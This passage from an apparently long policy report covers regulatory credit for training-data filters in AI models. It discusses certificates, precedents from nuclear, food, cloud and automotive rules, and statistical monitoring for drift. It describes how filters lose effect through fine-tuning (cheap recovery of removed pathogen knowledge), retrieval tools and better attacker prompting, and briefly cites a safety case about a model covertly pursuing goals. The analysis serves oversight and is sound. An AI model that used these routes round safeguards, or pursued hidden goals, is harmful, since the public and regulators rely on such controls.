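| Expiry date | Twelve months after the tests |
| Changes that void it | Further training, compression of the weights, a new tool, a different classifier, or the discovery of a dataset that skipped the filter |

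The 42% comes from the configuration with the weakest result, because the certifier does not know which configuration a deployer will resemble. Deployer A's own test supported 46%, so A would give up four percentage points to skip the comparison.

The entry for the classifier saves A more money than the entry for the filter. If the certificate covered only the filter, A would still have to show that its whole product stays below the 5% limit, and a 400-task test costs about $40,000. If the certificate covers the filter and classifier together, A can rely on the certifier's test.

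Deployer A can use this certificate as long as it runs the named classifier and limits the length of messages.

Deployer B can't rely on the certificate, because its library of papers breaks the conditions of use. Extending the certificate to cover a configuration with a library wouldn't help B either, since B's own test found no reliable benefit from the filter.

Deployer C changed the weights, so the certificate covers neither its hospital software nor the version it published. The developer could ask for a wider certificate that allows some fine-tuning, but nobody knows where to set the limit, because the amount of training is a poor guide. C could instead seek a certificate for its own version. That would require a twin fine-tuned on the same clinical texts, but hospitals that run C's software unchanged could then rely on the result much as A does.

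### Nuclear fuel: from measuring every assembly to checking for loading errors

The closest precedent for crediting something that happened earlier in a supply chain is burnup credit for spent nuclear fuel. Fuel becomes less able to sustain a chain reaction as a reactor uses it. A company designing a cask to store or transport spent fuel can ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to count that loss in the cask's safety analysis.

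Burnup credit has a large effect on the calculated *k*-effective, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A chain reaction dies out if this number stays below 1. In an example from NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance*, as revised in September 2012, a cask with 32 fuel assemblies has a *k*-effective of about 1.14 if the analyst assumes fresh fuel and about 0.87 with full credit for burnup. Designers had fitted that many assemblies into one cask by removing flux traps, which are water gaps between neutron-absorbing plates. Without some burnup credit, they could not show that the new casks were safe when flooded with ordinary water. The credit allowed them to remove a physical safeguard, much as a deployer might ask to remove a classifier.

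In 2002 the NRC's staff recommended measuring each assembly to confirm the reactor's records (Wagner, 2008, *Criticality Analysis of Assembly Misload in a PWR Burnup Credit Cask*). The 2012 revision also allows a company to measure only a sample if it can justify the sampling method, or to skip measurement if it analyses what would happen after a loading mistake and adopts extra loading procedures.

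That analysis assumes that the records or the staff are wrong. In one scenario, the cask contains a badly underused assembly that is more reactive than 95% of the fuel unsuitable for that cask. In another, moderately underused assemblies fill at least half the cask. In both, the chain reaction must still die out, with a safety margin that is normally 0.05 and never less than 0.02. The NRC considered such mistakes credible because its researchers had estimated the chance of misloading an assembly at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

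An AI regulator can use the same method before it grants credit to a class. It would assume that Deployer B's research assistant has been misclassified as a shop chatbot, then work out the effect of the credit. If the rule only waives a test, B keeps its classifier and the assistant completes about 7% of the misuse tasks. If the rule lets members switch off their classifiers and B does so, the assistant completes 69%. A class rule should therefore waive tests before it waives controls.

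The NRC also makes credit depend on how closely a design resembles one that researchers have already studied. For some of the neutron-absorbing materials in spent fuel, a company can apply a standard correction of 1.5% of the materials' effect if it uses the same software as the NRC's researchers and its cask resembles their reference design. The correction is 3% with other well-established software, and a company with a different kind of cask must do its own validation. Similarly, a certificate for a filtered model could reduce the credit for small departures from the tested configurations and require a new test for large ones.

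The physics of nuclear fuel does not carry over to data filters. Engineers can predict how fuel changes in a reactor from years of laboratory measurements. Nobody is trying to make the fuel in a cask more reactive, but attackers do look for ways around a filter. The NRC also had a further decade of research to draw on when it relaxed the 2002 recommendation, and no comparable record exists for data filters.

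### Food: relying on a supplier while checking it

American food law lets a factory rely on a control that someone else applied. For example, a biscuit maker can rely on the mill to control a hazard in flour. *Hazard Analysis and Risk-Based Preventive Controls for Human Food*, a draft guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration, calls this a "supply-chain-applied control".

The factory must have a written programme for such ingredients, according to *Requirement to establish and implement a supply-chain program* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. If someone other than the direct supplier applied the control, the factory must either verify it or obtain another organisation's verification, review it and record the review. For hazards that could kill or seriously injure people, eCFR's *Conducting supplier verification activities for raw materials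 and other ingredients* requires an audit at the supplier's site before the first use and at least once a year afterwards. The factory can do less only if a written determination explains why that is adequate. A government inspection can replace the audit if it took place within a year of the audit's due date, according to eCFR's *Onsite audit*.

Under these rules, the company that uses the ingredient keeps a duty of its own, and one good verification can serve many customers. An AI regulator could adopt both principles. A thousand deployers don't each need to visit the developer if they can all obtain and review the same auditor's report.

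However, a biscuit maker can test a delivery of flour, while a deployer can't test a model's weights to check which documents the developer left out of the training data. The biscuit maker can also change mills if its supplier refuses an audit. A developer that gives its model away loses no income when a deployer chooses another model, so it has little reason to agree to an audit.

The exemption for small food suppliers, which lets a factory accept written assurances from them instead of an audit, would be a poor model for AI. It makes some sense for food because a small business can reach only so many people, but a small developer can publish weights that anyone in the world can download.

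### Cloud services: relying on an assessment but not on the decision

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing the security of cloud services that federal agencies want to use. An agency that runs its software on an approved service can inherit protections such as data centre guards, but must still manage its own users' accounts. The statute, in Justia's *2023 U.S. Code* (2023), requires agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate when they decide whether to use a service. This presumption does not change an agency's responsibility for its own security, according to another copy of the statute, PolicyRisk's *Public Printing and Documents*. Agencies must also look for an existing authorisation before starting a new one and may add requirements where necessary, as Inside Government Contracts' *FY2023 NDAA Makes Notable Changes to FedRAMP Program* (2023)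 explains.

Deployer A's use of a certificate could work in the same way. The regulator would presume that the certifier had measured the filter's effect properly, and A would remain responsible for its chatbot. Agencies also send the programme a copy of each authorisation letter, so it has a record of who uses which service. A certificate for open weights needs a similar register, because the developer doesn't know who downloaded its model and could not warn them if the certificate proved wrong.

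FedRAMP deals with companies that continue to run the service, and its duties include providing a framework for continuous monitoring. That fits a hosted model but not downloaded weights.

The programme also shows how limited capacity can slow central review. ITIF's *Reforming FedRAMP* (2020) reported that the central board typically reviewed three cloud providers a quarter because it was short of resources. Each agency still had to examine the board's file and issue its own authorisation.

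### Car parts: listing the assumptions

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, uses the term "safety element out of context" for a part that a supplier designs without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle, and the company that installs the part has to confirm that those assumptions hold. If one of them is wrong, the part or the vehicle may need to change.

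A general-purpose model is also a part for an unknown product, and the standard suggests a practical form for the conditions of use. The developer would list its assumptions, and the deployer would sign off on each one. Deployer B could not sign off on "no document collection". Car engineers can state many of their assumptions as numbers, such as a voltage or a response time, and measure them in the finished car, but assumptions about what visitors will type into a chat window are much harder to write down or check.

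### What one misclassified deployment can cost

In an invented example, testing 30 sampled deployments instead of 1,000 saves $48.5 million. But suppose the class rule lets members drop their classifiers, and a product like Deployer B's is mistakenly classed as a chatbot. If that mistake raises the chance of a $10 billion incident by half a percentage point, the expected loss is $50 million, which is more than the saving. Half a point may be far too high for a single product, but the deployers keep the saving while the public bears most of the loss.

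If the rule had kept the classifiers in place, the misclassified product would have completed about a tenth as many tasks. Assuming the chance of an incident falls in proportion, the expected loss would be about $5 million.

If only one product in a class is misclassified, a random sample will rarely include it. In a class of 333 deployments, a sample of ten has a 3% chance of including it. The table shows how many misclassified products a class must contain for a random sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

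| Tests per class | Cost for three classes | Misclassified products among 333 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.5 million | 86 |
| 28 | $4.2 million | 33 |
| 210 | $31.5 million | 3 |
| 317 | $47.6 million | 1 |

A regulator that wants to find a single misclassified product this way therefore pays almost as much as it would for testing everything. Checking whether each product belongs in its class is much cheaper, because an inspector can see a search tool or a mismatched fingerprint without running any misuse tasks. The NRC's loading procedures include similar checks, such as looking at an assembly to see whether a reactor has used it, and asking an outside party to verify which fuel the staff selected. Checking all 1,000 deployments at $2,000 each would cost $2 million. The 30 tests bring the total to $3.5 million, the same as certification costs when every product qualifies.

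If deployers misclassified their products as often as nuclear staff misload fuel, 1 to 10 of the 1,000 would be in the wrong class before anyone checked. Deployers have far less practice with such rules, so the real number would probably be higher.

### Who could certify, and who would pay them

A certifier needs access to the developer's data, people who understand the target domain, and no stake in the result. Few organisations have all three in 2026.

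Private evaluators have the most direct experience. But according to Charnock and colleagues, the METR and Redwood Research team that investigated the Hugging Face incident could not query the model involved. The team also left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Neither that assessment nor METR's work at Anthropic examined pretraining data. The certificate estimated above would take about 14,000 hours, so a team of ten could finish little more than one a year.

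State-approved private verification bodies, like those in California's SB 813 as first proposed, could add capacity. Food law already has something similar. The FDA's examples of people who may qualify to audit suppliers include government employees and audit agents of accredited certification bodies.

Government institutes have expertise and no commercial interest in whether a safeguard passes. But staff of the UK AI Security Institute helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, so the institute would be certifying a method its own staff had worked on.

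A certifier can't fill these gaps with the developers' own safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%, and the best was 34%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores reflect written commitments, so the companies' actual practice may be better or worse. But phrases such as "as appropriate" leave a certifier little to check that practice against.

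If the developer chooses and pays the certifier, a strict certifier risks losing the next contract. The food rules forbid payment that depends on the result, as well as financial conflicts that influence it. This prevents bonuses for passing a developer, but a certifier known for leniency could still attract more customers. Yew and Judge see the same problem in credit-rating agencies. Making deployers pay would not solve it, because they also want the lighter duties.

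A better arrangement is for developers to pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and for the regulator to choose the certifier and pay it from that fund. The regulator can also have a different team repeat one of the ten configuration tests, which adds $50,000 to the cost of a certificate, and can publish the applications that failed. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer redact sensitive information from an assessor's report, while the assessor keeps editorial control and states whether the redactions affect the conclusions. The same rule should apply to certificates.

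### Choosing by how much the effect varies

The choice between the three routes depends on how much the filter's effect varies between deployments. The ratios for A, B and C were 0.42, 0.92 and 0.77, with a geometric mean of about 0.67. A rule for "products built on this filtered model" that used this mean would credit each of them with a one-third reduction, too little for A and too much for B and C.

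To find out whether a narrower class is uniform enough, the regulator can test ten randomly chosen members. Let *m* be the average of the ten values of ln *R*, and *s* their standard deviation. A cautious estimate of the ratio for the next, untested member is:

exp(*m* + 2.37 × *s*)

The factor 2.37 gives a 95% interval for one new result and accounts for there being only ten tests. Suppose the average ratio is 0.45, so *m* is −0.80. If *s* is 0.15, about what chance alone would produce in tests of 200 tasks, the estimate is 0.64 and every member of the class can receive a 36% credit. If *s* is 0.40, the estimate is 1.16 and the class gets no credit, even though the filter works well on average. The credit falls to zero when *s* reaches about 0.34.

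If a safeguard has much the same effect across a class of products, even those built on different filtered models, a class rule is the sound option that takes the least work, provided that an inspector checks each product's configuration and the products keep their other controls. If the effect depends on the model but hardly changes between that model's permitted configurations, a certificate for the model is better. If the effect depends on the configuration, as it does with retrieval and fine-tuning, the regulator should test each product or refuse credit.

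Nobody has yet published enough comparisons to estimate *s* for any class of deployments. The regulator could start as the NRC did, by measuring every product for which a deployer seeks credit and relaxing the requirement as results accumulate. Products like Deployer A's, with unchanged weights and no tools, are the most likely to move to certificates first.

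## Monitoring the effect and withdrawing credit

The test behind a credit covers the product only as it was when assessed. The regulator gave credit for the difference the filter made to what a user could get from the whole product, and that difference can shrink even if the model's parameters stay the same.

### How a fixed filter loses its effect

Some causes are the deployer's own decisions. The furniture chain might raise its limit on message length so that customers can paste in long order histories, which would also let a visitor paste in a scientific paper. A new search tool or another round of fine-tuning can also supply information the filter kept out, as the earlier experiments showed.

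Other changes come from outside the firm. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which covers AI systems that operate a computer for their users, lists redesigned screens, new permission prompts and altered tool interfaces among the changes that can reopen risks. Deployer B would face a similar change if a publisher added a thousand virology papers to the library overnight.

The provider of a hosted model can also replace it without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models. One DeepSeek model name covered ten documented releases over nineteen months. Only five of the nine companies documented a way for customers to stay on one fixed version, and none let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request was the one tested in the published safety evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift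 in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Deployers A, B and C run files they downloaded, so this cannot happen to them unless they move the model to a hosting company. Six of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined did not disclose whether or how they had compressed each model.

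Attackers can also improve while the product stays the same. Someone may find a better way of wording requests a year after the assessor's tests end. New public data can also help attackers. Maiwald and colleagues found that their protein models became good at a viral family only when trained on sequences from that family, and that training on other families was not enough. The researchers find this encouraging because it means that controls on access to data could help. It also means that a filter protects less once someone publishes a well-organised collection of the missing material.

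### A monitoring procedure

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not covertly pursue goals of its own. It recommends that a safety case state which changes in model version, deployment context or capability would invalidate it. When a regulator gives credit for a filter, the conditions of use attached to that credit can set the same limits. The regulator then needs to find out when a product no longer meets those conditions.

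| Task | Who does it | When | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of configuration changes | Deployer | Before a change goes live | A dated entry with the model's fingerprint, tools, document collections, instructions, message limit and classifier version |
| Re-test | Assessor chosen by the regulator | On a schedule, and after certain changes | The number of tasks attempted and completed, and the transcripts of successes |
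| Sample of real use | Deployer, where privacy law allows | Every three months | Counts, without customers' messages |
| Incident report | Deployer, or the developer if the model is at fault | Within a few days | What the product gave out, to whom, and which safeguards were running |
| Notices | Developer and deployers, to each other | When either learns that the filter is weaker than claimed | A copy, which it forwards to every registered deployer of that model |

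For the register, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests timestamped evidence that people can trace to earlier versions. An assessor who finds a problem in June can then see what changed in May.

Samples of real use contain names, addresses and, in Deployer C's case, patient details, so the deployer should read them itself and send only counts. These samples rarely include misuse. If one chat in 100,000 is an attempt to get help with a pathogen, a random sample of 1,000 chats has about a 1% chance of including one. Samples are more useful for checking the conditions of use, for instance by counting messages that contain long pasted documents or are in an untested language.

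The EU's Code of Practice is a partial precedent for incident reporting. Bengio and colleagues note that companies that signed it have committed to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office. That commitment covers model developers, so a regulator would have to make reporting by deployers a condition of credit.

Much of this procedure depends on deployers reporting on themselves. Charnock and colleagues see the same weakness in assessments triggered by particular events, because many such events are visible only inside the company, and the company may disagree that one warrants a review. The regulator should therefore make some unannounced visits and compare the live product with its latest register entry.

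### Detecting a rise from 25% to 35%

Deployer A's chatbot completed 25% of the misuse tasks without its classifier. Suppose its true rate rises to 35% because attackers have learned better methods, and the assessor's testers have learned them too. If the unfiltered twin still completed 120 of 200 tasks, A's creditable reduction would fall from 46% to 27%. With a classifier that misses 10% of harmful answers, the chatbot would complete 3.5% of the tasks instead of 2.5%. In a 400-task test, the upper end of the interval would rise from about 4.5% to about 5.8%, over the regulator's 5% limit.

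The assessor gives the chatbot 100 fresh tasks every month and raises an alarm if the result is too high to be plausible at a true rate of 25%. At the 5% level, the alarm line is:

0.25 + 1.645 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) = 0.321

If the true rate is 35%, the monthly result has a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100), or 0.048, and exceeds 0.321 about 73% of the time. If one test misses the drift, the next will probably detect it, and the chance that both miss it is about 7%.

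The assessor should switch the classifier off for this test. With the classifier running, the same drift is a change from 2.5% to 3.5%, and detecting it equally often would take about 1,350 tasks a month. The assessor should then check the classifier separately, for example by running it on a stored set of harmful answers.

The trouble starts when nothing has changed. Each test of an unchanged chatbot has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in a year is:

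1 − 0.95^12 = 0.46

(Both figures use the normal approximation. The exact values are about 70% and 42%, because the chatbot completes a whole number of tasks.) A regulator monitoring 1,000 unchanged products would get about 50 false alarms every month. If each false alarm suspended a deployer's credit, few deployers would want the credit.

The starting figure of 25% is also uncertain, because it comes from 50 successes in 200 tasks. If the true rate at approval was 30%, the monthly test would raise an alarm about a third of the time even if the product had not changed. Measuring drift from 31%, the upper end of the original interval, would prevent most of these false alarms but would cut the chance of detecting a rise to 35% to about 22% a month. A larger test at approval is a better solution because it would make the starting figure more precise.

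Monthly testing is also expensive. At the same $100 per task, it costs $120,000 a year, three times the price of the testers' time in A's original comparison. Quarterly tests would cost $40,000 and cut the yearly chance of a false alarm to 19%, but drift could go unnoticed for three months. It makes more sense for deployers to share the monthly test. If 700 of them rely on one certificate and run the same configuration, each would pay about $170 a year.

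### Tests designed for repeated looks

Farran (2026) states in *When Your Model Stops Working* that an ordinary fixed-size test, applied repeatedly to a stable model, will eventually raise a false alarm. Testing more often makes this happen sooner. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined a common practice, automatically repeating the test after every new observation, and found false alarms in 75% and 67% of runs on two datasets where nothing had changed.

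The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the year's twelve tests. Each test then has a significance level of about 0.4%, and the chance that a single test detects the drift to 35% falls from 73% to 38%. Restoring that chance to 73% would take about 205 tasks a month.

Another approach treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that the rate is still 25%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, apply it to AI audits. In its simplest form, the assessor starts with a stake of 1 and chooses a rate to bet on, here 35%. Each task that the chatbot completes multiplies the stake by 0.35/0.25, or 1.4. Each task that it fails multiplies the stake by 0.65/0.75, or about 0.87. If the true rate is still 25%, the average multiplier is:

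0.25 × 1.4 + 0.75 × 0.867 = 1

The assessor therefore cannot expect to profit from betting against an unchanged chatbot. By Ville's inequality, the stake in a bet against such a chatbot has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks it and whenever they decide to stop. The assessor raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the rate is 35% from the first task, the alarm comes after about 125 tasks on average.

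A drift that begins later is harder to catch this way, because the assessor's stake shrinks while the chatbot is stable. After six unchanged months, the stake would typically be about a millionth of its original size, and the alarm would then need nearly 700 more tasks. Zhou and colleagues address this by spreading the stake over possible starting dates. If the assessor sets aside a twelfth of the stake for each month, the part first bet when the drift begins has to grow 240-fold to raise the alarm, which takes about 225 tasks, or between two and three months. The chance of a false alarm over the whole year stays at or below 5%.

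This is slower than the uncorrected monthly test, which would usually detect the drift within two months. A bet on 35% would also gain almost nothing if the rate rose only to 30%, so Zhou and colleagues have a version that re-estimates the rate as results arrive. The acceptable delay depends on the credit. Three months may be tolerable if the credit only waived paperwork, but if it let the deployer switch off a classifier, the regulator should pay for more tasks to shorten the delay.

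Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor use earlier results to choose each new case, which ordinary tests do not allow. They tried this on a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy on individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%, and the automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak ones. An assessor could search in the same way for the kinds of misuse task on which a filter has stopped working. The regulator would first have to set a ceiling for each kind of task, because A's 25% is an average and some kinds will be above it from the start.

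Such an audit can fail a product quickly, after about 20 cases in some of the researchers' experiments. Passing takes longer, and the researchers prove that no valid test can usefully confirm a pass until the auditor has tested a number of cases fixed in advance. They also warn that a weak auditor will pass a weak system, so a regulator should not treat a year without detected failures as proof that the filter still works unless the testers were good.

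If a language model marks the answers, a provider's update to that model can also trigger an alarm by making the chatbot's success rate appear to rise. The assessor can check for this by having the scoring model re-mark a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. The date of an alarm also does not show when the change happened, and Farran finds that many existing methods confuse the two dates. The regulator needs the date of the change to know how long a deployer had more credit than it deserved.

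### What suspends credit and what does not

When a regulator suspends credit, the deployer's ordinary duties return at once and apply until a new test shows whether the credit is still justified. The product can stay on sale if it meets those duties. A deployer that switched off a control because of the credit should therefore keep it installed and in working order.

| Response | Events |
|---|---|
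| Suspend at once | The fingerprint no longer matches; further training or compression of the model; a new search tool or document collection; a message limit above the permitted length; a named classifier switched off or replaced; an incident in which the product gave real help in the target domain; news that a dataset skipped the filter; a change that the deployer hid |
| Re-test within a set time, keeping the credit meanwhile | An alarm from scheduled testing; new instructions that widen the subjects the product discusses; a new language or group of users; a new way of drawing out abilities; a new public collection of target-domain material |
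| Record only | New prices, opening hours or product descriptions; a redesigned web page; more servers running the same file |

Abraham and Bucknall propose a different division for hosted models. A large shift in capability would lead to a full re-evaluation, and a measurable drift in behaviour would lead to updated documentation. A change to a component, such as the search system or a classifier, would have to appear in a public log. This is a reasonable general rule on transparency but too lenient for credit based on a filter, because a new document collection can remove most of the filter's benefit on the day it goes live.

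The last row of the table keeps the system workable. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI in robots, recommends targeted tests for minor changes and a new evaluation for major ones, without complete recertification after every observation. Deployers will be tempted to call a change minor, so they should record even harmless changes in the register, where an inspector can sample them.

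Withdrawal ends the credit, so it should require more procedure than suspension. The EU AI Act's rules on certificates for high-risk systems offer a model. Under *Article 44*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the certifying body may suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate when a system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline. The body must act proportionately and give reasons, and the provider can appeal. For filter credit, the regulator should suspend first and hear the appeal afterwards, because the deployer only has to meet its ordinary duties in the meantime.

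The EU's time limits for certificates are too long to copy. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, certificates last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for the listed high-risk uses, and can be extended. The first public measurements of how much fine-tuning reverses a text filter are less than four years old. The Code of Practice has a more suitable schedule for filters. The law firm Kennedys says it has developers reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to believe the frameworks have been undermined.

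### Open weights and Deployer C

All of this assumes that someone can find the product and change it, as Deployer C can with its hospital software. C knows which hospitals have the software, can record the version each one runs, and can require them by contract to report any retraining. The regulator can keep the 9% reduction on record as long as the recorded versions match the one the assessor tested.

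C receives no logs when strangers run the weights it published, and no assessor can sample their use. Bengio and colleagues explain that platforms such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but that people who already have copies can keep them or post them elsewhere. C can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.

C's credit for its own service should therefore never pass to later copies. If a software firm downloads C's weights and wants credit for its own product, it has to register that product and have it tested. C can help by publishing the fingerprint of every version and posting notices on the download page.

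Suppose C learns that its latest clinical texts included virology papers and that the new version completes 65% of the misuse tasks. The regulator can suspend the credit for the hospital software, and C can go back to the earlier version there. Neither step affects copies already downloaded, so C has to compare each new version with the original model before publishing it.

### When a published result undermines a shared safeguard

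A single publication can weaken the case for hundreds of credits at once. For example, Maiwald and colleagues found that less than $80 of computing restored what a filter had removed from protein models. The regulator should first work out which claim such a result contradicts. This one applies to people who can fine-tune the weights, not to visitors to Deployer A's website, so A's 46% stands. If the result holds for a given model, the regulator should suspend any credit for that model that relied on the filter's resistance to fine-tuning, such as a certificate that allowed customers to fine-tune it. If someone published a way to get the same knowledge out of an unchanged model through an ordinary chat window, A would be among the first to lose its credit.

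The regulator should next check whether the result applies to the model in question. A result from protein models may not hold for a text model, because suitable data should be harder to find for text models. But the $80 figure can also overstate the protection, because it is the price of the most expensive recovery. In the researchers' 650-million-parameter model, one large group of viral sequences took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs to recover, but the group of dangerous pathogens took only 1.2 to 1.7. The groups for influenza A and for other viruses that infect humans had recovered by the first measurement, for about $2 or less at the paper's prices. A regulator should therefore judge a filter by the dangerous material that is cheapest to restore.

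While the certifier tries to reproduce the result on the certified model, the regulator can stop granting new credit that depends on the disputed claim and use the register to warn everyone who already has it. If the certifier reproduces the result, 700 deployers may lose the same credit on the same day. Comparing each product separately at $50,000 would cost $35 million and take far longer than the public should wait. The deployers should instead switch their controls back on, starting with those that had used the credit to remove one, and the certifier should repeat its tests once for all of them. A deployer that relied on the certificate in good faith should not be fined for the period before the warning, but it should be fined if it ignores the deadline for restoring its controls.

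To replace the weakened filter, the developer would have to train a new model, perhaps with Glarou and Jaggi's stronger method. That would be a different safeguard, so deployers of the new model would have to apply for credit again.

Regulators also need researchers to keep running such experiments. Maiwald and colleagues published theirs to show that other safeguards are necessary. The terms of service for hosted models can be an obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either directly or through clauses about competing products. They propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing. A regulator could go further and refuse credit for any safeguard whose developer forbids outsiders to test it.
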